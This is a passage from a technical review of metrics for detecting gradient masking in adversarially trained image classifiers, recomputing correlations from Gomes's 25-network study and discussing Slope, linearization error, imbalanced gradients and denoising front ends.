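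That is plausible, but the evidence that linearity explains the difference is indirect. The paper doesn't report $\gamma$ for the two networks in this comparison. In a separate experiment, a network trained with two-step LLR and one trained against 20-step PGD had similar distributions of $\gamma$. TRADES, a training method with no explicit penalty on $\gamma$, lost only 2.15 points of accuracy between a 20-step attack and the strongest one, compared with 3.11 for LLR and 7.97 for adversarial training. A network can therefore lose little accuracy as attacks get stronger without having been trained to reduce $\gamma$. Because LLR minimizes $\gamma$ directly, a low value in an LLR network is weaker evidence than in a network trained some other way.

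The penalty made very short searches more useful. Adversarial training with two PGD steps gave 0% accuracy under the strongest attack, but LLR with a two-step search gave 44.50%. A smooth loss makes adversarial examples easier to find but doesn't remove them. With a one-step search, LLR gave only 1.60%, although the loss surface that Qin and colleagues plotted for that network looked smooth.

#### Why a vulnerable network also scores badly

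A high $\gamma$ does not always mean that the gradient misleads an attacker. Cross-entropy is never negative, and this limits how steep a nearly linear loss can be. If a change $\delta$ raises the loss by a large predicted amount, the opposite change $-\delta$ should lower it by the same amount. But the loss can't fall below zero, so the prediction for $-\delta$ must be wrong if the clean loss is small. In symbols,

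$$0\le L(x-\delta)\le L(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)+\gamma$$

and therefore $\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\le L(x)+\gamma$. Putting this into the earlier bound gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta)\le 2L(x)+2\gamma$$

This ignores pixels so close to black or white that they can't change by the same amount in both directions. Qin and colleagues prove a related result using an approximation to the curvature of the loss. In their experiments, a penalty on $\gamma$ alone gave 49.38% accuracy under the strongest attack, close to the 51.13% with both penalties.

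This is useful for training, because a low $\gamma$ and a low clean loss guarantee a low worst-case loss. But the same guarantee implies that every vulnerable network has a high $\gamma$. If the clean loss is 0.1 and the worst-case loss is 6.0, $\gamma$ must be at least 2.9, even if FGSM finds the worst change in one step. So we can't use $\gamma$ to tell a masked network from an undefended one whose gradients are an excellent guide to the worst change.

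The scale of the loss makes this worse. Take a network with two classes whose margin falls in an exactly straight line from 2 to −1 over a full FGSM step. No network could be easier to attack with a gradient. Multiplying its logits by 10 nevertheless raises $\gamma$ about twelvefold:

| Multiplier of logits | Predicted gain in loss | Actual gain | $\gamma$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.19 | 0.83 |
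| 10 | 0.00000006 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With a multiplier of 10, $\gamma$ is as high as for the collapsed networks that Qin and colleagues trained with one or two PGD steps. Here $\gamma$ comes entirely from the shape of cross-entropy, since the margin is exactly linear. $\gamma$ is still informative for comparing adversarially trained networks with the same architecture and similar logits, as in their experiment. Comparing different kinds of networks also requires checking their logits and their accuracy under FGSM.

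### Linear-prediction errors that take less compute

Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement (ELLE), a training penalty that Teymourian and colleagues describe, avoids both the long search and the gradient. It draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ within the budget and picks a third point $x_c$ at random on the line between them. If $x_c$ lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $x_a$ to $x_b$, the error is

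$$E_{\mathrm{lin}}=\big|L(x_c)-(1-\alpha)L(x_a)-\alpha L(x_b)\big|^2$$

ELLE's measure is zero if the loss is linear, and it takes only three forward passes. But it samples the curvature in random directions, whereas $\gamma$ measures the worst error. For a CIFAR-10 image, a random point within the budget typically lies only about a hundredth as far along the FGSM direction as the FGSM result does, because most of the random pixel changes cancel out. ELLE can therefore miss curvature that occurs only in the attack direction. Because it squares the error, it is also even more sensitive than $\gamma$ to the scale of the loss.

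Gomes's linearization error predicts a logit instead of the loss. Let $k$ be the class that the network predicts for the original image, $z_k$ its logit and $\hat z_k(x')$ the value that the gradient at $x$ predicts for an altered image $x'$. The measure is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat z_k(x')-z_k(x')|}{|z_k(x')|}\right]$$

Computing the ratio takes one gradient and one additional forward pass per altered image. The ratio is better than $\gamma$ because it uses a logit, which avoids the flat part of cross-entropy, and because multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it, since the numerator and denominator change equally.

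The relative error is flawed because it divides by the actual logit, which has no natural zero. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the relative error. Suppose the gradient predicts a logit of 4 and the actual value is 2, so the relative error is 1. If the network adds 10 to all its logits, the two values become 14 and 12 and the error falls to 0.17. If it subtracts 1.99 instead, the actual value becomes 0.01 and the error rises to 200, although the gradient is equally accurate in all three cases.

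An attack pushes the correct logit down, often past zero, so some images will have tiny denominators by chance and can dominate the average. This is a likely reason one of Gomes's collapsed networks scored 3.4 at 8/255 but 148.5 at 16/255. As with the gain ratio, dividing the mean error by the mean change in the logit would be safer. Adding a constant to every logit would then not change the score. Using the difference between two logits instead of a single logit would also cover attacks that succeed mainly by raising the wrong class's logit.

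*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses this kind of error without the denominator. It measures the correct class's logit along the FGSM direction at a range of budgets, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared prediction errors. Using several budgets is sensible because a curved loss can happen to cross the predicted line at any one of them. But the result is in units of the logit and grows with the number of budgets, so it is comparable only between networks with similar logits, tested at the same budgets.

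### Slope

A ratio of predicted to actual gain removes the units. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Slope*, define theirs for one attack step of size $\eta$:

$$S(x)=\frac{\eta\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_q}{L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)}$$

When the change to each pixel is limited, $\delta$ is an FGSM step of size $\eta$ and the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. When the Euclidean length of the change is limited, the norm is also Euclidean. The numerator is the increase in loss that the gradient predicts, and the denominator is the actual increase after the step. Slope requires one gradient computation and one extra forward pass.

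Pintor and colleagues tested four networks. One used k-winners-take-all, a defence in which only the $k$ most active neurons in each layer pass on their output, which makes the loss jump abruptly as the input changes. Another used defensive distillation, and they attacked it once through the cross-entropy loss and once through the logits. They plotted a loss surface for each of the five cases and gave its Slope:

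| Network | Dataset | Slope |
|---|---|---:|
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | −0.002 |
| Distillation, attacked through cross-entropy | MNIST | 0.000 |
| Distillation, attacked through the logits | MNIST | 1.003 |
| Undefended | CIFAR-10 | 0.260 |
| Adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 1.188 |

Only the two cases with obfuscated gradients have a Slope of 0 or less. Pintor and colleagues take this to mean that the attack can't raise the loss or is moving in the wrong direction, so the attacker should revise the attack. When the Slope is between 0 and 1, the step raises the loss more than predicted. They describe a Slope of 1 or more as the ideal case, in which the prediction is consistent with the actual increase.

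That last reading is right only near 1. A Slope of 1.188 means that the step achieved 84% of the predicted gain, but a Slope of 80 means that it achieved 1.25%. A simple curved loss shows how the measure behaves as the step gets longer. Let the change in loss along the FGSM direction be $4t-5t^2$, where $t$ is the share of the budget used. The gradient at the image predicts $4t$, so

$$S=\frac{4t}{4t-5t^2}=\frac{1}{1-1.25t}$$

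| Share of budget $t$ | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Slope | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.14 | 0.875 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.79 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 80 | 0.0125 |
| 0.8 | 3.20 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 1 | 4.00 | −1.00 | −4 | −0.25 |

The loss peaks at $t=0.4$ and returns to its starting value at $t=0.8$ without any abrupt change, but Slope climbs towards infinity just before $t=0.8$ and jumps to minus infinity just after it. The order of the negative values is also misleading, because values closer to zero indicate worse predictions. A Slope of −4 means the loss has fallen below its starting value by a quarter of the predicted gain, while −0.002 means it has fallen by 500 times the predicted gain.

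The inverse ratio, actual gain divided by predicted gain, avoids the jump. In this example it is $1-1.25t$, which falls steadily from 1 as the gradient becomes less useful, passes through zero when the step achieves nothing and turns negative when the step moves the loss in the wrong direction. For a quadratic loss it equals $(1+r)/2$, where $r$ is the ratio of slopes that SORA uses to set its step size.

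The jump also distorts averages. Pintor and colleagues propose the mean Slope over many images as an overall score for a network. Suppose 99 images have a Slope of 1.1 and the step on the last one lowers the loss by 0.5% of the predicted gain. That image's Slope is −200, which pulls the mean down to −0.91, a sign of obfuscated gradients, even though the gradient predicts the change in loss well on 99 of the 100 images. If the ratio were inverted to divide the actual change by the predicted one, the last image would contribute −0.005 and the mean would be 0.90.

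The inverse ratio also has a weakness, because it divides by the predicted gain, which is almost zero for a very confident network. In the two-class network with logits multiplied by 10, the predicted gain was about $6\times10^{-8}$ and the actual gain was 10, so the inverse ratio is roughly 160 million. Averaging the actual and predicted gains separately before dividing limits the influence of single images, but it doesn't help if the network is this confident on all images. Calculating both gains from the difference between two logits avoids the problem and gives a ratio of exactly 1 for that network.

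Slope for the same network is 0.000 to three decimal places, as it is for distillation attacked through cross-entropy, but here one FGSM step finds the worst change. (If a gradient is exactly zero, the step doesn't move the image and Slope is zero divided by zero, so a reported 0.000 must come from tiny gradients or from how the program handles that case.) Slope can therefore be near zero whether the step fails completely or succeeds completely, and only the loss after the step shows which happened.

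Slope describes the loss only over the step used to measure it. Pintor and colleagues used steps of at most 0.01 per pixel value, about a third of a budget of 8/255. In the quadratic example, a 0.01 step gives a Slope of about 1.7, which they would count as ideal, even though a full-budget step lowers the loss. Their setting suits PGD, which takes short steps, but an evaluator checking whether accuracy measured with FGSM is trustworthy has to set $\eta$ to the full budget.

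Slope is best suited to debugging an attack. A negative value means that a step meant to raise the loss has lowered it, and the evaluator can change the loss function or the step size and measure again. The distilled network's Slope rose from 0.000 to 1.003 when the attack switched to the logits, although the network stayed the same. Slope is less suited to ranking networks by masking, because it does not move in one direction as the gradient's prediction gets worse. It first rises without limit, then becomes negative and approaches zero. A vulnerable network with an informative gradient can also score anywhere from 0 to 1.

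## How the metrics rank the same networks

Gomes appears to be the only researcher to have compared several of these metrics on the same networks. He used 25 CIFAR-10 networks, of which three were undefended, eleven were trained with simple defences and eleven with published defences. The simple defences include FGSM and PGD training, training on single-step attacks aimed at the least likely class (as in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments), penalties on the network's derivatives, and gradient clipping, which caps the size of gradients. He attacked each network with FGSM, PGD and SPSA at perturbation sizes of 8/255 and 16/255, with AutoAttack at 8/255, and with PGD with no limit on the perturbation size.

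He then calculated five metrics on 5,000 images per network: the FGSM–PGD cosine, PGD collinearity, the linearization error, the gradient norm and the DeepFool-based cosine. He wanted to know how closely each one follows two targets, FGSM accuracy minus AutoAttack accuracy and FGSM accuracy minus PGD accuracy. He left out Slope, which Pintor and colleagues had proposed a year earlier.

Gomes draws his conclusions from test images, but the table shows his results for eight of the networks on training images. Most of the networks classify nearly all of the clean training images correctly, so low accuracy is mostly due to the attack. The attack budget is 8/255 throughout, and accuracies are percentages.

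| Network | FGSM | PGD | Auto-Attack | FGSM–PGD cosine | PGD collinearity | DeepFool-based cosine | Gradient norm | Linearization error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.063 | 0.037 | 0.208 | 0.0007 | 1.76 |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 96.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.474 | 0.1124 | 1.10 |
| Least-likely-class training at 16/255 | 98.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.194 | 0.309 | 0.0240 | 0.43 |
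| Gradient clipping | 62.5 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.109 | 0.057 | 0.019 | 0.0001 | 1.45 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 100.0 | 99.0 | 60.5 | 0.517 | 0.360 | 0.006 | 0.0015 | 0.01 |
| Feature Scatter | 98.5 | 97.5 | 64.0 | 0.532 | 0.369 | 0.020 | 0.0021 | 0.02 |
| FGSM training, not collapsed | 77.5 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 0.688 | 0.566 | 0.728 | 0.0039 | 0.07 |
| PGD training | 75.5 | 67.0 | 61.0 | 0.718 | 0.596 | 0.745 | 0.0049 | 0.07 |

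Gomes concludes that the FGSM–PGD cosine and PGD collinearity work best. Both fall as the two targets rise, and he argues that they indicate both whether masking is present and how severe it is. He also finds convincing correlations for the gradient norm and for the linearization error at 8/255. The DeepFool-based cosine does worst, which he attributes partly to DeepFool.

The metrics rest on intuition and experiment, without a firm theoretical basis. A network with a strongly curved loss isn't necessarily vulnerable, so a bad score doesn't prove that its robustness is false.

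### Recalculating the correlations

His training-image results for all 25 networks are detailed enough to check how the metrics rank them. The next table gives each metric's correlation with FGSM's overestimate relative to AutoAttack, with signs chosen so that a positive value means the metric gets worse as the overestimate grows. The rank correlation uses only the order of the networks, which limits the influence of extreme values.

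| Metric | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| FGSM–PGD cosine | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| PGD collinearity | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Linearization error | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Gradient norm | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| DeepFool-based cosine | 0.39 | 0.31 |

In the first column, the metrics fall in the order that Gomes's conclusions suggest. But the gradient norm's correlation of 0.54 comes almost entirely from two networks that collapsed during FGSM training and have far longer gradients than the others. Without those two, the correlation drops to 0.09. The gradient norm can therefore detect this kind of collapse, but it barely helps to compare the other networks.

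The linearization error can lead an evaluator to opposite conclusions about the same network, depending on whether it is measured on training or test images. On training images, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter have the two lowest errors of all 25 networks, although FGSM overestimates their robustness by 39.5 and 34.5 points. On test images, their errors are about 3.0 and 2.0, among the ten highest. The cosine changes much less, from 0.52 to 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation and from 0.53 to 0.48 for Feature Scatter.

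The cosine and collinearity both work very well as yes-or-no tests for masking in defended networks. Gomes identified six networks as masked from the attack results. These are the two collapsed networks and the four others in the first table that have a defence and a large gap between FGSM and AutoAttack. On test images, all six have a cosine below 0.49, while the sixteen other defended networks score at least 0.58. Collinearity separates the same two groups, with no defended network scoring between 0.31 and 0.43. No metric was guaranteed to separate the groups this cleanly, though a threshold chosen after seeing the scores may not work as well on new networks.

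Ranking networks by how much they mask their gradients is harder. Least-likely-class training at 16/255 produced the largest overestimate, 98 points, yet three other defended networks have lower cosines. One of these, the network with gradient clipping, has an overestimate of 62.5 points. The two metrics agree even less in the middle of the range, where FGSM overestimates five networks by between 29.5 and 44.5 points, while their cosines run from 0.06 to 0.62.

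The network with the cosine of 0.62 was trained on the least likely class at 8/255. FGSM overestimates its robustness by 29.5 points, only five fewer than for Feature Scatter, but Gomes doesn't count it as masked. Its cosine is also higher than the 0.60 of a network trained with a weak penalty on its derivatives, whose robustness FGSM overestimates by just 7 points. So the cosine can miss considerable masking in networks that are not extreme cases.

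### Undefended networks score as badly as collapsed ones

The undefended networks cause much of this disagreement. On test images, the fully trained ResNet-18 has a cosine of 0.064, and the two collapsed networks have cosines of 0.066 and 0.067, so the three look equally masked on these scores alone. On training images, though, FGSM overestimates the undefended network's robustness by 44.5 points and that of the collapsed networks by 89 and 96.5. PGD reduces the accuracy of all three to zero.

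Leaving out the three undefended networks raises the correlation between the cosine and FGSM's overestimate from 0.80 to 0.95. This supports using the cosine to compare networks that have some defence. It also means an undefended network is a poor choice for the "masked" end of the scale, even though it is the easiest to obtain.

The low score is correct, because FGSM moves images in a very different direction from PGD on these networks. But an undefended network has adversarial examples in so many directions that FGSM often succeeds even with a poor one. For example, Gomes's third undefended network, a ResNet-18 trained for only 20 epochs, has a cosine of 0.29 on training images, not much higher than the 0.22 of the network with the 98-point overestimate. Yet FGSM reduces its accuracy to 6.5%, so it has little false robustness.

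The cosine also depends on training time. The same architecture scored 0.29 after 20 epochs and 0.06 after full training, close to the 0.07 of the fully trained, undefended WideResNet-28. In this small comparison, training time made far more difference than architecture, the factor Gomes warns about.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) also reports that FGSM left an undefended network with some accuracy. A WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 26.41% under FGSM and 0% under PGD, so a difference of 26 points can occur without any defense.

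### Two networks that also deceive PGD

Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are the most instructive networks in the set, because PGD overestimates their robustness almost as much as FGSM does. Feature Scatter, described in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019), is a form of adversarial training. It alters a batch of images together to move the network's internal features for the whole batch as far as possible from those of the clean images. Adversarial Interpolation trains on altered images with altered labels.

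On Gomes's test images, FGSM accuracy exceeds PGD accuracy by only 4 points for Feature Scatter and 2.5 points for Adversarial Interpolation, but it exceeds AutoAttack accuracy by 32.5 and 37 points. Someone who compared only FGSM and PGD would conclude that neither network masks its gradients.

Croce and Hein tested the same two defences with AutoAttack on the full CIFAR-10 test set, and Ma and colleagues report their accuracies under FGSM and PGD. Combining the two papers gives an independent check on Gomes's figures:

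| Defence | FGSM minus PGD: Gomes | FGSM minus PGD: check | FGSM minus AutoAttack: Gomes | FGSM minus AutoAttack: check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature Scatter | 4.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 40.8 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 2.5 | 4.5 | 37.0 | 40.5 |

The pattern is the same. PGD reveals about a fifth of FGSM's overestimate for Feature Scatter and a ninth for Adversarial Interpolation.

On test images, these networks have cosines of 0.48 and 0.45, while the other nine published defences score between 0.65 and 0.77. The cosine therefore singles out a problem that was not visible in PGD's accuracy. However, both scores are far better than those of the collapsed networks, and a reader couldn't tell from them that AutoAttack succeeds on more than a third of the images that withstand PGD.

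The gradient norm barely differs between two networks that PGD and AutoAttack separate clearly. On test images, the norm is 0.022 for Adversarial Interpolation and 0.024 for the FGSM-trained network that did not collapse. On training images, accuracy under AutoAttack is 38.5 points lower than under PGD for Adversarial Interpolation, and 7 points lower for the FGSM-trained network.

#### The checklist depends on the attack and the sample

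The usual checks for masking give inconsistent results on the two networks, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter. Gomes compared SPSA, a query-based attack, with PGD, a gradient attack. The two differed by only half a point on test images for both networks, but SPSA was weaker on training images. Ma and colleagues ran SPSA with many more queries on 1,000 images, and it was again weaker than PGD. SPSA fooled Adversarial Interpolation on 24.8% of images and Feature Scatter on 28.2%, compared with 27.5% and 31.4% for PGD.

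Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation pass the test with SPSA as the query-based attack but fail it with Square Attack. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, Square Attack reduced Feature Scatter's accuracy to 59.12%, while their improved version of PGD, using the cross-entropy loss, reduced it only to 64.42%. For Adversarial Interpolation, the figures were 66.88% and 71.40%.

The test with an unlimited budget is just as unstable. When Gomes let PGD change the pixels of training images without limit, only Adversarial Interpolation (1.5%) and Feature Scatter (0.5%) kept any accuracy out of the 25 networks. He apparently used 200 images, so these percentages amount to three images and one image. Ma and colleagues, however, found that an unlimited PGD attack succeeded on every image.

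In the remaining checks, FGSM was weaker than PGD, attacks transferred from undefended networks were weaker still, and 100,000 random changes to each of 1,000 images produced no adversarial examples where PGD had failed. Both defences passed every check, but AutoAttack removes more than half, or nearly half, of the accuracy they had under PGD, leaving each with less than 37% accuracy.

#### Why more steps don't help

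Ma and colleagues explain the failure with what they call imbalanced gradients. Many attacks try to raise the margin loss $z_{\max}-z_y$, where $z_{\max}$ is the highest logit of any wrong class. The gradient of this loss has two parts:

$$\nabla_x(z_{\max}-z_y)=\nabla_x z_{\max}-\nabla_x z_y$$

If the second part is much larger, the attack mostly moves in the direction that lowers the correct class's logit, even when raising the wrong class's logit would be more effective. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a single input value of 0 that an attacker may change by up to 2. The dominant part of the gradient leads the attack to +2, where the classifier is still right, but moving to −2 would have fooled it. Cross-entropy contains the same $-z_y$ term, so it can mislead an attack in the same way.

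On both networks, PGD did better when it ignored the correct class and only raised $z_{\max}$. Ma and colleagues based an attack on this finding. It optimizes one of the two terms for 20 steps, then the full margin for 80. This reduced accuracy to 45.07% for Adversarial Interpolation and 42.16% for Feature Scatter, while PGD with 400 steps and 100 restarts reduced it only to 70.70% and 64.10%. The extra computation did not help because almost every run followed the same dominant term.

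They suspect label smoothing, which both defences use. The usual training target gives the correct class a probability of 1, and label smoothing spreads some of that probability evenly over the wrong classes. When they added it to ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under their own attack hardly changed (44.70% to 44.54%). PGD's overestimate relative to their attack therefore grew from 0.6 to 6.6 points. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) also concludes that label smoothing can mask gradients and inflate estimates of robustness.

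Ma and colleagues propose a metric for this imbalance. They take the pixels where the two parts of the gradient pull in opposite directions and divide them into two groups, according to which part is stronger. For each group, they add up the absolute values of the margin's gradient, giving $r_1$ and $r_2$. The gradient imbalance ratio is

$$\mathrm{GIR}=\max\left\{\frac{r_1}{r_2},\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right\}$$

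Computing the ratio requires two gradients per image and no attack. The ratio is correctly high for Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, but it doesn't rank other networks reliably. Ma and colleagues report a higher ratio for MART than for Sense, both of which are also forms of adversarial training. Yet PGD overestimates MART's robustness by 4.3 points relative to their attack, and Sense's by 20.7. They point out that the ratio describes the gradient only at the original image and can change as soon as an attack moves away from that image.

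### FGSM is part of both the metric and the target

Gomes's main result is partly circular. FGSM's change to the image is one of the two directions in the cosine, and FGSM's accuracy is the first term in both of his targets. PGD also appears in the cosine and in one of the targets. When FGSM moves an image in a bad direction, the cosine falls and the image is more likely to stay correctly classified, so we should expect the cosine and the targets to be correlated. Collinearity uses only PGD, but it isn't fully independent of FGSM if PGD starts from the clean image, because PGD's first step then has the same direction as FGSM's.

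The circularity matters because few researchers now rely on FGSM to show that a network is robust. They are more likely to report PGD accuracy, so it is useful to know how much lower that accuracy would be under AutoAttack. In Gomes's tables, PGD overestimates robustness on training images, compared with AutoAttack, by 38.5 points for Adversarial Interpolation, 33.5 for Feature Scatter, 15.5 for gradient clipping and at most 7 for every other network.

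With this target, the correlation across the 25 networks is −0.06 for the cosine and 0.02 for collinearity. The linearization error and the gradient norm correlate weakly in the wrong direction, at −0.25 and −0.17. The metric that Gomes ranks last has the strongest correlation, at 0.62. Adversarial Interpolation, gradient clipping and Feature Scatter have the three lowest DeepFool-based cosines of all 25 networks, on both training and test images. On test images, they score between 0.14 and 0.21, and the next lowest network scores 0.34.

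This evidence is not enough to call the DeepFool-based cosine the best metric. The correlation comes from only three networks, and the score varies widely among networks without much masking. The metric also gives 0.79 to a network that collapsed during FGSM training at 16/255, a better score than the PGD-trained network's 0.75. Presumably the collapsed network's boundary is so close to the images that the gradient is still accurate when DeepFool reaches it, which would hide the kind of masking that FGSM suffers from.

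The DeepFool-based cosine comes closer than the other metrics to one common definition of masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) counts gradients as masked if they don't usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. It tested for this by plotting the loss surface, which was full of spikes, rather than by computing a score. Gomes's ranking of the metrics would have been quite different if he had chosen PGD's overestimate as the target.

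The cosine's near-zero correlation also depends on which networks are included. The lowest cosines belong to networks that PGD reduces to 0% accuracy, so PGD can't overestimate their robustness. Among the 15 networks with more than 40% accuracy under PGD, the correlation between the cosine and PGD's overestimate is 0.83. Most of this comes from Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, which have the lowest cosines in the group and by far the largest overestimates. A low cosine is therefore informative only for networks that look robust under PGD.

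### Small samples and a lack of replication

Gomes's accuracies for FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that he tested 200 images per network. The SPSA accuracies on training images are all whole percentages, so he probably used 100 images for that attack. If so, the half-point differences between SPSA and PGD on test images are too small to mean anything.

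With 200 images, a measured overestimate of 39.5 points has a standard error of about 3.5 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a collapsed network from a robust one, but not to rank the better networks. For the nine published defences without obvious masking, FGSM's overestimate on training images ranges from 4.5 to 10 points, or 9 to 20 images. Most of the differences within this group could easily be due to chance. The metrics use 5,000 images and are much more precise, so most of the imprecision in the comparison comes from the overestimate they are supposed to predict.

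Gomes's gap between FGSM and AutoAttack for Feature Scatter is 8 points smaller than the gap calculated from the larger samples. That difference is about two and a half standard errors, so sampling error may not fully explain it. The two sets of experiments may have used different FGSM settings or selected their images differently.

The paper is a preprint by one author and is visibly unfinished. The paragraph on the metrics' lack of a theoretical basis begins with a bracketed note about whether to remove it, and the captions describe the scores as percentages, although they are cosines, norms and ratios. These flaws don't make the numbers wrong, and the check against larger samples supports the overall pattern for two of the networks. But between 2023 and 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the comparison or used the metrics to rank a new set of defences.

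The closest later test is in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), which does not cite Gomes. Durgule measured the cosine between successive gradients during a 20-step PGD attack, a measure almost the same as PGD collinearity. The test used small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. Two were trained with PGD, one at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1).

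| PGD training budget | Cosine at the first step | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.758 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule measured the cosines with an attack budget of 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust. At 0.2, the network with the much lower cosine is far more robust. Durgule concludes that a network can be robust without well-aligned gradients. If that is right, an evaluator who used collinearity to look for masking would have suspected the more robust network.

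Durgule measured robust accuracy only with PGD, so the network trained at 0.2 might instead be masking its gradients, in which case the low cosine would correctly indicate masking. AutoAttack could have settled this, but Durgule leaves it to future work. The cosine also rose during the later steps of the attack, so Gomes's average over all steps would have shown a smaller difference between the networks.

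Gomes's own results show the opposite. His network with PGD training at 16/255 has a collinearity of 0.68 on test images, compared with 0.59 for the one trained at 8/255. So a larger training budget goes with better-aligned gradients in one study and worse-aligned gradients in the other.

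## Networks that mask their gradients and still score well

Almost every metric discussed so far uses gradients, or attacks that follow them, to judge whether gradients can be trusted. If gradients are misleading at every point an attack reaches, these metrics may be misleading too. Gomes hoped evaluators could detect masking without designing an attack for each defence, but that works only if heavily masked networks reliably get bad scores.

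Gradient attacks can all fail together, so running more of them doesn't solve the problem. Mahmood and colleagues tried PGD, PGD with momentum and AutoAttack's version of PGD on their ballot-reading ResNet-20 networks. Masking affected all three attacks when they used the cross-entropy loss. One network kept 16% accuracy against PGD with momentum even when the attack could change every pixel completely.

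Spiking networks are an extreme case because their all-or-nothing signals have no usable derivative, so the evaluator has to choose a substitute. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) warns that a poor substitute makes such a network look robust. *MPD-SGR* (2025) reports that its spiking defence passes the usual checks for obfuscated gradients under two different substitutes. Testing two is better than testing one, but both could be poor substitutes.

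### A front end that defeats gradient attacks

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. They froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser, using adversarial training with PGD. Training lasted at most one epoch at a learning rate of around $10^{-6}$, whereas ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes dozens of epochs. The method worked every time, on three datasets and several architectures.

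The front end has none of the components that usually obfuscate gradients. It is fully differentiable, and it has a skip connection, which adds the input image to the output and normally helps gradients pass through. Because the front end hardly changes the image, Boytsov and colleagues were able to bypass it. They ran PGD with the gradient of the classifier alone and tested the resulting images on the complete network.

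The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The ordinary PGD attack used 50 steps and 5 restarts. A random ensemble consists of three networks, and the program picks one at random each time it makes a prediction or computes a gradient.

| Network | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD bypassing the front end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
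| Single, with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random ensemble, with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

PGD lowered the accuracy of the single network with a front end by only 3 points, although the network had no robustness. PGD therefore overestimated the network's robust accuracy by 88 points. AutoAttack's gradient attacks were somewhat more effective but still left the network with 75% accuracy.

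How can a component that barely changes the image ruin the gradient? Write the front end as $f(x)=x+r(x)$, where $r$ is the small change it makes, and let $L_c$ be the loss of the classifier alone. By the chain rule, the input gradient of the complete network is

$$\nabla_x L = \big(I+J_r(x)\big)^\top\,\nabla L_c\big(f(x)\big)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_r$ contains the derivatives of $r$. A function can be tiny and still have large derivatives. For a single pixel value, take $r(x)=0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$. It never changes the pixel by more than about a quarter of one of its 255 steps, but its slope ranges from −10 to 10. The slope of $f$ then ranges from −9 to 11 and has the wrong sign at about 47% of points.

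Boytsov and colleagues' measurements are consistent with their front ends working this way, but don't establish it. They found no infinite or undefined gradients, and the most extreme gradient values were 10 to 100 times larger in magnitude in networks with front ends than in ordinary networks. An attack that estimated slopes from finite differences, which smooth out such ripples, reduced the single network's accuracy to 5%.

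The training objective would also explain the result. A frozen classifier can't become robust, and a front end trained this briefly can't do much to repair the image. But the front end can lower the loss under PGD by misdirecting the attack. This would be the second solution that Tramèr and colleagues described for single-step training, except that here it defeats an attack with many steps.

#### The ranking reverses

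The effect was even stronger when the frozen classifier had itself been adversarially trained. In the next table, the "gradient attacks" are those in AutoAttack. The transfer attack computes adversarial examples on the classifier without its front end. All attacks used a budget of 8/255.

| Classifier's training budget | Single: gradient attacks | Single: with Square Attack added | Single: transfer | Ensemble: AutoAttack | Ensemble: transfer |
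|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

AutoAttack overestimated the first ensemble's robustness by 72.6 points and the last one's by 35.0. It also ranked the three ensembles incorrectly, in the reverse of their order under the transfer attack.

#### What the single-step gap would show

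Boytsov and colleagues don't report accuracy under FGSM, so the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy has to be inferred. Their single ResNet-18 with a front end has 91% accuracy with no attack and 88% under PGD. If FGSM is no stronger than PGD and doesn't correct existing errors, accuracy under FGSM must lie between these figures, so the gap is at most 3 points. The gap was 5.2 points for Teymourian and colleagues' PGD-trained network, so on this metric a network with no robustness would look less masked than a robust one.

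If FGSM beat PGD, the gap would be negative, which is a warning sign. PGD seems to raise the loss very little on most images, so the loss gap would probably be small too, and the gain ratio would be unreliable because it would divide by a small number.

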